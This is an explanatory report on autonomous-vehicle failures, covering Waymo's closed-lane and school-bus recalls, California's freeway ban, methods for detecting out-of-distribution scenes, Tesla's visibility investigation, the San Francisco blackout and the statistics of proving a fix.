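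| Belief that the next lane is closed | Penalty for entering a closed lane | Expected loss from moving over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | The car stays in its lane and brakes |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | The car enters because it hasn't recognised the closure |
| 95% | 8 | 7.6 | The car enters although it has recognised the closure |

Better perception would correct the second row but not the third. In the third row, a penalty of 8 would be lower than the loss from braking even if the car were certain that the lane was closed, so engineers would have to raise the penalty.

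A penalty above 200 would keep the car out in the second row too, even if its perception didn't improve. But the car would brake hard whenever there was a 5% chance that the next lane was closed, including the 19 times out of 20 when the lane was open. On a busy freeway, that could cause a rear-end crash.

Slade's account fits either cause. The Washington Times (2026) quotes him as saying that the car "started freaking out" near the merge. A planner might move into an empty lane to avoid merging vehicles. But a car that had mistaken the closed lane for an open one would also have had reason to speed up, because the lane ahead was clear.

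### What the June update changed

Waymo's first report on the recall, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. The amended version lists three changes that address entry into construction zones and speed inside them:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better.
- It gives them a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone.

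The third change is useful when the first two have failed, because the car can slow down before it has confirmed the mistake. Waymo also improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in a possible construction zone, changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better, and made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a zone. Remote help can do little to prevent the entry itself, because a car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds a person might take to look at the images and answer.

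Waymo began sending out the software on 16 June, and all its driverless cars had it by 29 June. The amended report says the company "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June. But *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, and the blog post *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) says the return started in Phoenix that day.

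Both dates can be right if Waymo first sent cars onto freeways without public passengers and opened freeway rides to customers a month later. This is an inference, but it is more likely than a mistake in the report. Waymo submitted the amended version a week after the 25 June restart, so that date wasn't a plan that the company later postponed.

### Why are cones hard to read?

A row of cones closes a lane even though most of the row is empty space. In a taper, the row slants across a lane to move traffic out of it. The FHWA's *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2023) recommends that the distance between cones in a taper, in feet, be no more than the speed limit in miles per hour. Alongside the closed lane, the cones can be up to twice as far apart.

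At 65 mph, this allows gaps between cones of 20 metres in the taper and 40 metres beside the closed lane. The Jaguar I-Pace, which carries Waymo's fifth-generation system, is about 4.7 metres long. A planner that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will find room to drive between them, as the seven cars did in May.

The taper is also hard to recognise from its first few cones. For a lane 12 feet (3.7 metres) wide, the manual's formula gives a taper 780 feet (238 metres) long at 65 mph. With cones 20 metres apart, each is 0.3 metres further into the lane than the one before. The first three cones therefore look much like a row along the edge of the road, which would mean the shoulder is closed and the lane is open.

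At freeway speeds, the software has less time to wait for more evidence. A car travelling at 65 mph needs about 155 metres to stop gently, if it reacts in half a second and slows by 3 metres per second every second. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second every second, shortens this to about 75 metres but gives the driver behind less time to react.

At 150 metres, a cone 71 cm tall is about three pixels high in an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 110 degrees. A lidar that measures every 0.2 degrees leaves 52 cm between neighbouring points at that distance, so it may miss the cone. Cameras with a narrower view show more detail, but the car may still have to decide before it can clearly see the whole taper.

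The signs before the taper give the car much more time. The manual's usual freeway layout places the first sign about a mile (1.6 kilometres) before the closure, almost a minute away at 65 mph. Crews often park a trailer with a large flashing arrow at the taper itself, and the manual requires the largest kind of arrow to be legible from a mile away. If the software reads a sign warning that the right lane is closed and stores that warning, it needs only a few cones to confirm the closure. If a lorry hides the sign, or the software discards the warning after the car passes it, the cones are the only evidence left.

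### Joining the cones into a barrier

A program can treat neighbouring cones as parts of one barrier if they are close enough together. Suppose it joins cones up to 25 metres apart, and its detector misses one cone in ten. In a taper of 13 cones, the detector has a 69% chance of missing at least one of the 11 cones between the two ends, if its errors are independent. Each miss leaves a gap of at least 40 metres, which the program would treat as an opening.

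Raising the limit to 45 metres would close most of these openings, along with the normal gaps beside the closed lane. But the program might then join cones that don't belong together. If a crew has put a few cones around a broken-down van on the shoulder and others at the next exit, the program could draw an imaginary barrier between the two groups that crosses an open lane.

Distance alone is therefore a poor guide. The program should also use the cones' overall direction, the warning signs, the arrow board and the behaviour of other traffic. If every vehicle ahead is leaving a lane that looks empty, the lane is probably closed. Other traffic provides the least evidence late at night, when there are few vehicles to watch and crews do much of their work.

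### Training on work zones

Few public driving datasets contain many examples of roadworks. Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected images and videos of work zones for *ROADWork* (2024) and found that general-purpose vision models did badly on them, including models designed to detect any object a user names. Training on the new dataset raised average precision for work-zone objects by more than 25 percentage points.

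Sign reading also improved when one network found each sign and a second network read the text from an enlarged image of it. The score for how closely the output matched the true wording rose by 14 points. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from the small size of the letters, a problem that is worse at freeway distances.

*ROADWork* also includes the paths that cars took through the work zones. A network trained on these paths was accurate to within half a degree for 75% of paths and 54% of the points the car should aim for. Half a degree is an error of 0.9 metres at a distance of 100 metres, so the predicted point would usually still be in the correct lane, but at 400 metres the error is 3.5 metres, almost a full lane.

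These scores measure skills that a robotaxi needs, but not how often it would enter a closed lane. A detector could find 95% of the cones and still miss the one that completes the barrier. A more direct test would count how often a complete driving system drove into closed lanes when the barriers had gaps that looked passable.

### Can a road agency warn the car?

Road agencies know about most roadworks before they start. They can publish closures in the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), a machine-readable format developed with the US Department of Transportation. Each record gives the stretch of road, the start and end times, and the general effect on traffic. It can also show which lanes are closed and whether workers are present.

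A feed of lane closures can make weak sensor evidence much more useful. Suppose a car detects two distant orange shapes, and that this detection is 20 times as likely before a closed lane as before an open one. If 1 lane in 1,000 is closed and the car has no other information, the chance that this lane is closed is only 2%. If the feed lists a closure there, and 70% of listed closures are in place at the stated time, the same detection raises the chance from 70% to 98%.

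The other 30% in this example would be closures that started late, finished early or never happened. Rain may cancel a night's paving, and a fast crew may remove its cones two hours early. WZDx lets an agency mark whether it has verified the start and end times, but planned times can still turn out to be wrong. Some arrow boards can report their position and whether they are switched on, which is better evidence than a schedule that work has started.

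Missing records are more dangerous than outdated ones. Agencies publish feeds voluntarily, so coverage varies. Lane details are optional, so a record may show a closure without identifying the lane. A feed of planned work also can't list a closure that police improvise to clear debris, such as the one on Interstate 280 in November. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a lane is open, and the car still has to detect cones.

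A feed might have prevented the six Phoenix events, since the operator could have routed its cars away from the closed ramps in advance. It would probably have been less useful on 18 May, when the cars moved into a closed lane beside open traffic, because the record would have had to identify the right lane and where the closure began. A 100-metre error in the starting point hardly matters for route planning, but a car travelling at 65 mph takes more than three seconds to cover that distance.

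Waymo's report doesn't name the source it has used since June to identify planned roadworks.

### Eleven more events

Rivers, citing the second recall's documents, reports that the cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that in the first eight cases the cars failed to recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. It also says that Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions on 6 November to keep them out of closed lanes. If so, the last three entries happened despite that restriction.

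Three Waymos also entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The date with more support is 5 November, which would place the cars among the first eight. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, and SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* both give that date. The number of cars also matches the three events of 9 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, says the incident happened "last week". However, KQED also uses "last week" for the Interstate 280 incident, which happened on 6 November. If the later date is correct, the restriction failed at Burlingame as well as the software.

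It is unclear why the June update didn't prevent these events. The software may have learned to recognise only the kinds of closure that had caused trouble in the spring. Or it may have recognised some of the autumn closures but given priority to another hazard. Tiền Phong's account points to a recognition problem, but it is a second-hand summary and describes only the first eight cases.

The June recall concerned freeway construction zones and cars with the fifth-generation system. The November recall, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system. A lane can be closed without any construction, for example because of a crash, so Waymo may have concluded that the software needed to recognise any closed lane, not only roadworks.

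### California's order and the national pause

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo's from all freeways in the state on 11 November. The order became public six days later, and Waymo then said that it had also suspended driverless freeway trips elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where the company had allowed these trips: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway testing with specialists at the wheel.

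The national pause may have started earlier than the announcement suggests. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo tightened its restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and all 4,488 cars had the temporary remedy by the end of 11 November. Rivers says this remedy removed the cars' ability to use freeways. If both are right, Waymo had taken its driverless cars off freeways across the country by the day of California's order.

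Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November without a final remedy. The temporary remedy keeps robotaxis out of closed freeway lanes by pausing all freeway rides. In California, the pause could change the routes robotaxis take, make rides longer and affect how their cost compares with Uber or Lyft, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

### No collisions, so why act?

Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane events, and Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were rare. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, so 11 events in 40 days is about one for every 260,000 trips.

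But most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane. Eleven failures would be a rate of 1.1% if the cars had met 1,000 closures in that time, and 11% if they had met 100. The number of closures the cars handled correctly would therefore be much better evidence than the number of trips.

Eleven events without a collision are also too few to show that entering a closed lane is safe. If a car had a 24% chance of hitting something each time it entered one, and the events were independent, there would still be a 5% chance of no collisions in all 11. The true risk may be far lower.

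DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman explained the decision to KQED, saying that the cars posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. Cones can't stop a car, so road workers on foot depend on drivers to stay out of closed lanes.

The DMV also acted because the problem had come back in November, after restrictions and corrective measures meant to address the May incidents. Another assurance that Waymo had updated the software would therefore have carried less weight. The order requires Waymo to provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before the DMV will consider letting them return. Waymo was still working on a fix when Rivers wrote on 30 November.

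## How does a car know that it does not understand a scene, and what does it do then?

Waymo's June update slows a car when the software detects that the car may have entered a construction zone. This works only if the software measures the uncertainty of its best guess. Developers have several ways to measure uncertainty, and each misses some errors. The hardest cases are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning sensor data unlike anything in a model's training data. Examples may include a flooded underpass or a row of patrol cars weaving across a freeway.

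### Confidence scores

The cheapest warning sign is a network's own confidence. A network that labels objects first calculates a raw score for each label. It then turns the raw scores into percentages with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Here zᵢ is the raw score for label i, pᵢ is the confidence in that label, and n is the number of labels. Suppose a network can label a vehicle as "ordinary traffic", "parked" or "broken down", and gives a slow car raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in "ordinary traffic" is 54.6 / 58.3, or 94%. A planner that doubts any label with confidence below 80% would correctly accept this one.

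The same network then processes images of a patrol car holding back traffic, as on Interstate 280 in November. It has no label for a police car closing the road. Nothing in its training data looks much like this scene, so all three raw scores are low, at 1, −2 and −3. But the confidence in "ordinary traffic" is still 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, and those are the same as before. The planner uses the wrong label and searches for a path past the patrol car.

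A test based only on the percentage can't catch a confident error of this kind. One remedy is to use the size of the raw scores too. The energy score, which *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) cites among the standard methods, is based on the logarithm of the sum in the formula's denominator. That logarithm is 4.1 for the slow car and 1.1 for the patrol car, so a threshold of 2 would separate them. The threshold wouldn't help if the network gave the patrol car high raw scores as well.

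Confidence also has to be calibrated, meaning that predictions the network makes with 94% confidence should be correct about 94% of the time. Engineers test this by grouping predictions with similar confidence and counting how many are correct. If the network is overconfident, they can divide all the raw scores by a constant before applying the formula. Dividing by 2 lowers the slow car's 94% to 74%. It lowers the patrol car's confidence by the same amount, so the planner treats both labels as less certain but still can't tell which is wrong.

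Calibration also applies only to the kind of data engineers used to check it. A network that is well calibrated on dry streets may be badly overconfident in snow.

### Second opinions

Several networks can give a better warning than one. Engineers train, say, five copies of a network from different random starting values, and each copy estimates the probability that the next lane is closed. If all five output 55%, the evidence is probably ambiguous, as a few distant cones would be. If they output 95%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 10%, the average is also 55%, but the standard deviation is 35 percentage points. The copies agree on familiar scenes because they learned the same answer from the training data, so a wide spread suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

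Running five networks takes about five times as much computing as running one. The networks may also all give the same wrong answer, since they were trained on the same recordings.

Another approach measures how far a scene is from the training data. A network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the software calculates the distance from that list to the nearest stored list from the training images, or to the tenth nearest so that one odd training image matters less. Engineers might set the alarm at a distance that 99% of ordinary images stay below. The other 1% would trigger false alarms, about one every ten seconds in a car that processes ten images a second, so the software should wait for several unusual images in a row before raising the alarm.

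Distance from the training data measures how unusual a scene looks, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A lorry painted like a giant fish may be far from any training image but harmless. A one-way street that the city reversed last night can be dangerous even though it looks much like thousands of streets in the training data.

Comparing sensors can catch a confident error because the comparison doesn't rely on the network's own confidence estimate. If the camera network labels a patch of road as clear with 99% confidence, but lidar measures a solid surface there, at least one of them is wrong. The same applies when live data conflict with the map, although most such mismatches have harmless causes. Neither comparison helps much with hand signals. When a car misreads an officer's wave, camera and lidar both show a person standing with one arm up, and the error is in interpreting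 the gesture.

### What does a 95% detection rate cost?

Researchers usually compare these detectors by their false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) defines the false-alarm rate as the share of familiar pixels a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

The best false-alarm rates have fallen quickly. On RoadAnomaly, a standard test, *LARAD* (2026) reports 3.96%, compared with 17.74% for a method published in 2023. On another benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan, it reports 2.51% for anomalies in general and 0.07% for obstacles.

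These rates are per pixel, so they are hard to translate into driving. An image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 2.1 million pixels. If a third of them show the road, a rate of 2.51% would mean about 17,500 familiar pixels flagged in every image, and a rate of 0.07% would mean about 490. Scattered specks do little harm because software can discard them. But if the 490 pixels formed one patch, it would be 22 pixels across, large enough to look like an object in the lane.

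The scores also leave out most of each image. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) points out that the usual benchmarks count only pixels on the road and pavement, not the sky, buildings or vegetation. A detector can therefore score well while raising many false alarms elsewhere in the image. The paper tests its own method mainly on LostAndFound, a set of 1,203 test images of small obstacles, because the labels in that set make it possible to score the whole image.

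Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, compared eight detectors on AnoVox, which they call the largest synthetic dataset for finding anomalies in driving scenes. They concluded that the methods transfer effectively to road scenes. But the scenes were simulated, and the detectors may do worse on real ones, just as networks that detect map changes did much worse on real changes than on artificial ones.

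Choosing the threshold is also a problem. In these tests, researchers use the anomalies themselves to find the threshold that catches 95% of them, but an engineer has to set it before the car meets anything strange. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests software agents rather than cars, found that a detector could separate normal from abnormal data well and still be slow to cross an alarm threshold chosen in advance.

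Most of the driving benchmarks also concern unusual objects. They are useful for cases like a mattress on the freeway, but in many of the failures in this report every object was familiar. A detector could find every unusual object on the road and still raise no alarm when police tape fell off a bumper or an officer disappeared behind a lorry.

### Checking the cameras and the weather

A car can also check directly whether its sensors are working and whether conditions are within its operational design domain (ODD). For example, if the map shows poles 50, 100 and 150 metres ahead and the car detects only the first, visibility is probably below 100 metres. If its makers tested the system only in visibility of 150 metres or more, the car should treat itself as outside its ODD, even if every network's confidence is high. The car can use thermometers, wheel slip and weather forecasts to check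 other limits.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has fewer types of sensor to compare, because Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla wrote software to detect when the camera view has degraded, so that FSD can warn the human driver supervising it in time to respond.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Tesla's FSD software works in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, by 18 March 2026. In the crashes it reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

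Tesla started developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that there were other crashes it doesn't know about, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a consistent search for them.

NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. In an opening document with the same title, the agency put the number of vehicles at about 3.2 million and listed six more incidents to examine.

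In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, NHTSA asks for data that would show how well the software works: the alarm thresholds, the numbers of correct, false and missed detections, and the time from when an obstruction comes into view to its detection, and from detection to the driver's alert. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false braking in poor visibility, since such changes can make the software miss more real problems.

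An alert also has to get the driver's attention. According to the letter, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and NHTSA asks why. A driver looking out of the side window can hear a chime but can't see a yellow message. NHTSA also asks about the company's public claims, including one in a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Drivers who believed that would have less reason to watch closely in snow.

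Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a result since, so the investigation remains open. It hasn't established that the system is defective or that cameras alone can never be safe. But a car without lidar or radar has one fewer way to detect that its cameras have missed something, and its software has to detect a bad image from the image itself.

### From slowing down to stopping

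When a car detects that it may be misreading a scene, it should start with responses that do little harm if the alarm is false.

1. **Slow down.** At 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second every second needs 26 metres to stop. At 30 km/h it needs 11. Slowing also gives the sensors more time to collect evidence.
2. **Widen the margins.** The car leaves a longer gap to the vehicle ahead and more room beside anything it can't classify.
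3. **Reroute.** If the trouble is still beyond the next turning, the car can avoid it without having to understand it.
4. **Ask for remote assistance.** This helps when the car can wait safely for an answer.
5. **Stop.** The car seeks a minimal risk condition, preferably off the road.

A car doesn't have to go through all five responses. If an unidentified shape is ten metres ahead, the car should brake at once. If it has been following a closed road for a minute, it may already have missed the last turning. Weak evidence justifies the first two responses because they barely affect the passenger or other drivers, but the last requires stronger evidence.

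Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but on a freeway it can cause a crash. Suppose a driver is travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) when a van ahead changes lanes and reveals a stationary robotaxi 60 metres away. If she reacts in half a second and brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, she still hits it at about 50 km/h. Many drivers would react more slowly.

On a freeway, a robotaxi that does not understand the scene should keep moving, slowly if necessary, until it reaches a shoulder or an exit. Roadworks may have closed both, so the car has to detect trouble earlier than it would in town. Keeping the fleet off freeways, as Waymo did in November, is a crude but effective substitute for early detection.

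A car that stops out of everyone's way at an emergency scene may be blocking an ambulance two minutes later. Firefighters also need room for hoses and ladders, and a driverless car has no driver they can ask to move it. The US Department of Transportation has pressed developers to fix this. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes its warning that a driverless car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

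The car therefore needs a place to stop as well as a reason to stop. Before it enters a narrow street full of flashing lights, it can still turn onto another street. Once it is between two fire engines, every option is bad, and the least bad may be to follow a firefighter's gestures back out, if it can interpret them.

### Asking a person

The car requests remote assistance when its software can't choose between possible actions, or when a company rule requires a person to confirm its choice. It sends camera images and a question to a support centre, and the request waits until somebody is free. That person typically sees live video and a display of the objects and lanes the software has detected, then answers the question or suggests a path. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, describes Waymo's "fleet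 response" agents as people who respond to questions from the driving software.

The car still does the driving, so if the agent says a lane is open and a cyclist then appears in it, the car should stop anyway. This limits the damage from wrong advice and from delay, since an answer that was right when given may be wrong two seconds later.

But the car's own safety checks can't correct every mistake. An agent who is asked only whether the traffic light is dark may correctly answer yes and miss an officer at the edge of the picture holding traffic back. An agent who has approved 50 routine requests in a row may also look less carefully at the next one. The car would then enter the junction against an order that neither the software nor the agent had noticed.

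If one in 100 of Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips led to a request, a rate chosen only for illustration, agents would get 5,000 requests a week, or about 30 an hour. That workload seems manageable, but if 1% of the answers were wrong, agents would give about 50 wrong answers a week.

Waymo told San Francisco officials that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. That is about 11,760 working hours a week. At three minutes each, 5,000 requests would take 250 of those hours, or about 2%.

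The average is misleading because requests don't arrive evenly. At three minutes each, 70 people can answer 1,400 requests an hour. If 2,000 arrive in one hour, 600 are still waiting when it ends, and the next car to join the queue will wait about 26 minutes. Adding staff helps, but the operator would have to pay a very large number of people to sit idle for most of the year, so it is cheaper to prevent the cars from all requesting help at once.

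Some stalls take much longer than three minutes. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports an estimate by Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, that stalls take an average of about 20 minutes to resolve. It also reports that some of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines. Police officers in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty robotaxi to make it call support.

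### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. But they sometimes also asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go.

That precaution worked during smaller power cuts and for part of this one. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the cars got through the early stages without many problems, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the evening went on, more cars reached dark junctions and requested confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog and left some cars waiting on already congested streets.

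Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to company data that city officials cited in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That is about one long stop for every four or five dark signals crossed, although ordinary traffic jams must have caused some of them.

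Officials told ABC7 News that people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. CBS News reports that 63 cars stopped in junctions to wait for instructions, and these may be the same cars. Some cars also trapped each other. A commentary from CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, notes that staff may need to free stalled robotaxis in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

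At 4 p.m., Waymo said it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company's co-chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the co-chief executive replied at 8:24 p.m. that her teams had cleared the locations on his list before 7 p.m. and were still finding new ones.

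Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. Dispatchers called its first-responder line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. The line was meant to be the backup for cars that couldn't get help by themselves, but the surge in requests also delayed the staff who answered it.

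In January a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's count was also small, at three or more vehicles, but these did more harm than the hundreds that only slowed traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

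The role of lost mobile coverage is less clear. CBS News reports that the 5G network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, while Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Faster answers or fewer questions would have helped if the cars were waiting in a queue, but agents could not have answered cars that had no connection. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one.

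Either way, perception seems to have been a minor part of the problem. The cars could recognise a dark signal and had a sensible rule for handling it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the problem an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025). Waymo had set up the confirmation rule when its fleet was much smaller, and the rule made sense for each car alone because an extra check delays one car by a few seconds.

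Waymo responded by sending its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests for confirmation, because when the whole district is without power, a signal that appears unlit is much more likely to be off than to be a camera error.

But police officers were directing traffic at some of the junctions that evening. A car that crosses dark junctions more readily has to be at least as good at noticing when an officer's signals have replaced the four-way-stop rule. The crash of 8 May came less than five months later, and it is not known whether the new software played any part in it.

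The company also promised better emergency procedures. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company said it had tracked the storm of 18 November 2026 in advance and reduced its Bay Area fleet, but it paused the service only after robotaxis had stalled on flooded streets. Cummings wants federal rules to require backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, which would give an operator no time to take its cars off the road first.

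## How can anyone tell that such a failure has been fixed?

In November 2025 Waymo updated its driverless cars to make them stay stopped for school buses. A year later, federal regulators were investigating why most of the reported violations had happened after the update. The case is unusually well documented because in Austin, one of the cities involved, every school bus carries cameras that record cars passing it illegally.

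### The school-bus recall

Waymo's filing for recall 25E084, published by NHTSA, describes a planning error. The cars detected the bus and stopped, or began to stop. But the software also has a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The feature caused this problem only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.

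The remedy made the cars prioritize staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of the way. Waymo sent it to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six violations in Atlanta since May, three months before the August release, so the earliest must have had another cause.

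School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. Five came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the software. Such a delay can't explain the four violations between 11 December and 12 January listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

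The last of these had yet another cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the planner's priorities could not have corrected that answer.

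A fix for one cause can work as designed while the cars keep breaking the same law. Waymo's recall addressed one software fault, but the school district was counting every time a car illegally passed a school bus.

Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). On 6 November NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 cars, to assess whether the remedy was adequate (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

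### How many clean encounters are enough?

In January, Waymo was already claiming a "material improvement". The Austin figures are consistent with an improvement but don't establish one. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cites 19 violations by late November, or about three every two weeks of term. Allowing for holidays, there were five or six school weeks between the end of the update and mid-January, which would have produced about eight violations at the old rate. The district's count rose by only five, from 19 to 24, but even if the rate hadn't changed, chance alone would produce five or fewer about one time in five.

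A long run without any failures is better evidence, and its strength can be calculated. If a car fails in a fraction p of encounters, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. After 300 clean encounters, the car could still be failing 1% of the time, and after 3,000 it could be failing 0.1% of the time.

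Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). If 2,000 a week involved a stopped bus with active signals, and 20 school weeks passed between the last citation and the query, the cars would have had 40,000 such encounters. With no failures among them, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.0075%, or about one in 13,000.

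But some failures may not have led to citations, because the police can issue one only if somebody records the violation. If only one failure in ten would have led to a citation, the bound rises to 0.075%. The calculation also needs the true number of encounters, which is unknown. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus.

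The number of miles driven is a poor substitute for the number of times the cars have encountered a given situation. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the summary that opened the first investigation, noted that the fleet had passed 100 million miles. The table uses invented frequencies to show what that distance would prove about three situations if the cars had handled every encounter correctly.

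| Situation | How often a car meets it | Encounters in 100 million miles | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic light | Every mile | 100 million | 0.000003% |
| Officer directing traffic | Every 20,000 miles | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| Officer hidden by a lorry after giving an order | Every 5 million miles | 20 | 14% |

The last figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because 3/n is slightly too high when n is small. A car that has driven a hundred million miles without a fault could still disobey one hidden officer in seven.

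The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and representative of those the car will meet later. Suppose a tester runs ten trials at each of 30 junctions, for a total of 300. If the junction's layout decides whether the car fails, the tester learns little more from ten trials at a junction than from one. The tester then has about 30 pieces of evidence, and the bound is 10%, not 1%.

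Unrepresentative trials are worse, because running more of them can't make up for a situation the testers left out. If a car always fails when a lorry hides the officer but never fails otherwise, it will pass every trial with the officer in plain view.

Evidence about an old software release applies to the next one only if nothing relevant has changed. The school-bus fault appeared when Waymo changed its software's predictions, even though its rules for buses stayed the same. Engineers therefore have to repeat old tests after every release, including tests of features they didn't mean to change.

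### What each test can miss

The easiest test is to replay a recording of the failure through the new software. Waymo could use the sensor data from 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it in the first known case of the fault. If the new software still tells the car to go, the fix has failed. If it tells the car to wait, the recording soon stops being useful, because the original car drove on and its cameras no longer show what a waiting car would see. The replay can therefore show that the new software doesn't set off at that moment, but not whether it would wait until the driver retracted the stop arm.

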